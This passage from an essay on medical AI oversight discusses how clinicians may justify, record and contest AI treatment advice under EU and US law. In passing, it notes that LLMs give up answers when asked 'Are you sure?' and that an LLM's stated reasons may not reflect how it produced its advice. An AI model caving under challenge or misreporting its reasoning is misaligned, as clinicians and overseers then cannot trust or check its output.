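The paper's compromise is harder to defend. Dr Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which Pozzi and colleagues present as a better-informed decision. But a short course still puts the patient at risk of bleeding and may treat the clot less effectively. If she moves towards PE-TER's recommendation only because it differs from hers, she is changing her answer because it was challenged, as LLMs do when someone asks "Are you sure?" She needs a better reason, such as good results in similar patients.

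PE-TER's advice reflects the results of patients who were stable and "overall healthy", which is an odd comparison for someone with kidney disease and a history of bleeding. If PE-TER really made that comparison, Dr Parker has found an error to contest, and compromising with PE-TER's advice would keep part of that error.

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol could handle every disagreement. They are probably right, but some of their alternatives, such as repeating tests or suspending treatment, cause the same delay they criticise in second opinions. A hospital still needs a default for cases that nobody can resolve in time.

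### Can a clinician responsibly use unexplained advice?

Some critics of opaque AI would say that Dr Parker cannot responsibly accept or reject PE-TER's advice at all unless she knows how it arose. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A clinician is responsible for a treatment decision and must be able to justify it.
2. To justify following or rejecting advice, the clinician must know the reasons behind it.
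3. An opaque system doesn't reveal its reasons.
4. The clinician therefore cannot justify either choice.

Jongsma and Sand come close to this position. They hold that physicians must justify agreement as well as disagreement, and cannot do either adequately when a system is opaque. They worry less about simple tasks such as recognising skin cancer from its appearance, where the link between what the model detects and the disease is fairly certain. Their remedies include making systems easier to understand and training physicians to check whether a system's accuracy is declining.

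The dispute is mostly about the second premise. Few people would reject the first, and the third is true of many systems. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus. They reject the claim that a clinician who uses unexplained AI neglects due diligence, and compare such AI with clinical guidelines. They add that critics often equate using an opaque system with letting it decide or consulting nothing else.

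The comparison holds, up to a point. A GP who follows a blood pressure guideline has seldom read every trial behind it, but can justify the prescription by explaining how the guideline was produced and why it fits the patient. A pharmacist could similarly point to tests showing that a dosing model works well. Physicians also accept a good deal of ignorance about how treatments work. One side of the debate that Blackman and Veerapen review points out that physicians regularly prescribe metformin, a diabetes drug, without fully understanding its mechanism.

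It fails where the clinician needs to check the advice against one patient. A guideline states the conditions under which it applies, and anyone who doubts a recommendation can look up the evidence. The vancomycin pharmacist could check whether a guideline covers joint infections but had no way to check this for the model. A critic quoted in the review makes a similar point about lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder: a doctor can withhold it from a patient who differs greatly from the people in the trials, because the doctor knows which factors went into the decision.

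Good test results may also fail to carry over to a new hospital. Another critic in the review describes a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development. When a hospital in Thailand used it, poor lighting left many images ungradable. A guideline can fit a new hospital badly too, but clinicians can usually see why.

The second premise is therefore too strong. A pharmacist can responsibly follow an unexplained dose if the hospital has tested the model on similar patients and nothing about this patient is unusual. It can also be responsible to reject a dose because the infection is in a joint. Contesting the advice takes more explanation than deciding whether to follow it, because the pharmacist also needs to know what needs correcting.

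### Should clinicians have to record their reasons?

Jongsma and Sand argue that clinicians have a duty to have reasons for their choices, which is different from a duty to write those reasons down. Hospitals that want written reasons have to decide which choices require them.

Written reasons can expose faults in a system. If several pharmacists note that the dose is too low for joints, the developers know what to check. Reasons can also protect clinicians from unfair criticism. In the Kenyan trial, a panel judged how clinical officers had responded to red alerts, and short notes from the officers might have changed some of its verdicts.

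Most override menus ask for reasons only when the clinician rejects the advice, which makes accepting it less work. The German physicians who tested the antibiotic system foresaw this pressure to accept. Requiring reasons for partial departures too would push clinicians towards accepting the whole plan, including the parts they doubt.

Such a rule would also miss the more dangerous errors. Clinicians in the ear study would have had to explain all 104 of their rejections, but not the 16 wrong answers they accepted. Requiring reasons for both choices would have covered those 16, but clinicians would have had to give 499 explanations.

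| Rule | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons required | No extra work, and no push towards either choice | The hospital learns little about the system's errors |
| Reasons for rejection only | Objections go on record | Acceptance becomes easier, and accepted errors leave no explanation |
| Reasons for both | Both choices take similar effort | Clinicians write so much that many entries may be meaningless |
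| Reasons for both, in high-risk cases only | Clinicians spend the effort where errors do most harm | Someone has to define high risk, and ordinary cases can still go wrong |

The last rule looks the most practical, although the case for it rests on reasoning rather than a trial. Hospitals should define risk by the harm a wrong treatment could do, because if they used the AI's stated confidence, its most confident errors would escape scrutiny.

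The wording of the question also matters. A reviewer would learn as little from "Agree with AI" as from the "physician approved override" entries in the Saudi records. It would be better to ask the clinician for one fact they checked, such as the site of the infection or the latest kidney result. For routine decisions, an optional comment box and regular reviews of a sample of cases, including those where the clinician accepted the advice, should be enough.

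### Human oversight in EU law

The EU AI Act regulates oversight mainly through system design. Under Article 14, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse the output".

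Article 14 doesn't require a clinician to give reasons for an override or the system to respond to an objection. An ordinary override button could therefore satisfy Article 14's override provision while providing almost nothing that Leofante and colleagues require for contestation. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some AI-assisted decisions, but that right applies to a separate list of uses and doesn't extend to AI merely because it is a medical device.

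These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, and Cobalt, another law firm, lists medical devices among those products. In practice, this covers AI devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

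The rules may change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing (2026), writing before the Omnibus became law, described a December 2025 European Commission proposal to make the medical device rules the primary framework for such products. Until the EU settles this, a hospital that buys a treatment adviser cannot assume that Article 14 shaped its design, and should ask the vendor how clinicians can override or correct it.

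### Independent review in US law

US law asks whether the software is a medical device in the first place. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals;
- it displays or analyses medical information;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional;
- it lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

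In guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets these conditions. It recommends that developers describe the software's inputs, logic and supporting data in plain language so that clinicians can review its recommendations independently. Under the revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software solely because it recommends a single option, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate.

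Under the review condition, a model whose basis nobody can review remains a device, and the FDA may still authorise it. The condition only requires the software to make a review possible, so a clinician does not have to carry one out.

Even a careful clinician may not be checking the real basis for an LLM's advice, because the reasons the LLM states may not reflect how it produced that advice.

### How jurors might judge the clinician

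Neither set of rules determines who pays when a patient is harmed. In a US malpractice case, the central question is usually whether the physician gave the care a reasonably competent colleague would have given. The physician remains the most obvious person to sue, although the patient may also have a claim against the hospital or the developer.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how ordinary people might judge such cases. They gave 2,000 US adults scenarios in which an AI system recommended standard or non-standard treatment, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more leniently than those who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, physicians gained no similar protection by rejecting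 the advice and providing standard care.

If real jurors think the same way, a physician has a legal reason to accept conventional advice even when the patient is an exception. A hospital that requires physicians to give reasons only when they reject advice would add to that pressure. Hospitals could offset some of it by making it easy to record why the patient was an exception, since an override logged without a reason may look careless.

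More recent evidence comes from diagnosis. In a 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Although the radiologist made the same error in both cases, participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had found the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too.

These experiments measure the reactions of people who read a short scenario alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case with each other, and many claims settle before a jury hears them. Unlike a survey, a court decision also applies the law to specific facts and may guide later courts. The experiments help predict how clinicians' choices may look to lay people, but a hospital's lawyers can't rely on them as statements of the law.

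### Who can challenge a team of agents?

Responsibility is harder to assign when several AI agents produce a recommendation together. One agent may read the scan, another search the guidelines, and a third write the plan. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the human reviewer may never see the intermediate outputs individually. A clinician could then approve a sensible-looking plan without knowing that the first agent had misread the scan. Later audits can protect future patients but come too late for this one, and the paper leaves open whether they could count as oversight under Article 14 or whether the EU would have to amend the law.

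Nguyen, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI systems that recommend treatments need to be contestable because an explanation alone doesn't let anyone correct the output. They propose a framework that combines structured argumentation with role-based contestation, in which people challenge the system according to their part in the patient's care. As a position paper, it offers no evidence that the design improves treatment.

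If a daughter who manages her father's medicines says nobody is home to give him a midday dose, the system should accept her word. But it shouldn't delete a drug interaction warning because she thinks the interaction is unlikely. Separate roles are appealing because without them, a system would have to treat both objections alike or leave an LLM to decide whose word counts.

Answering objections also requires roles. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026) assigns four. For each role, the table adds an objection from the vancomycin case that it might handle.

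| Role | Responsible for | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | Clinical decisions within their professional authority | This dose is too low for this patient's knee |
| Service owner | Deadlines, escalation and handovers | Nobody replied before the next dose was due |
| Model owner | Validation of the model, its prompts and its searches | The model underdoses joint infections in general |
| Data steward | The source and quality of the data | The record doesn't contain the site of infection |

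In this design, a task that passes between organisations stays with its current owner until someone else accepts it, which would keep an objection from getting lost between a hospital and a vendor. The design also divides responsibility more fairly than a single override button, because the pharmacist is responsible for today's dose but not for how the model handles joints in general.

All four roles belong to staff or organisations, so patients and families would still need their own way to object. *Rethinking Health Agents* (2026) proposes an AI collaborator that takes part in decisions among three or more parties, using a fictional child's care as an example. Such a system will sometimes receive opposing objections from a parent and a clinician. It could record both and show where they conflict, but a person with the authority to decide would have to choose the treatment and explain the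 choice to the family.
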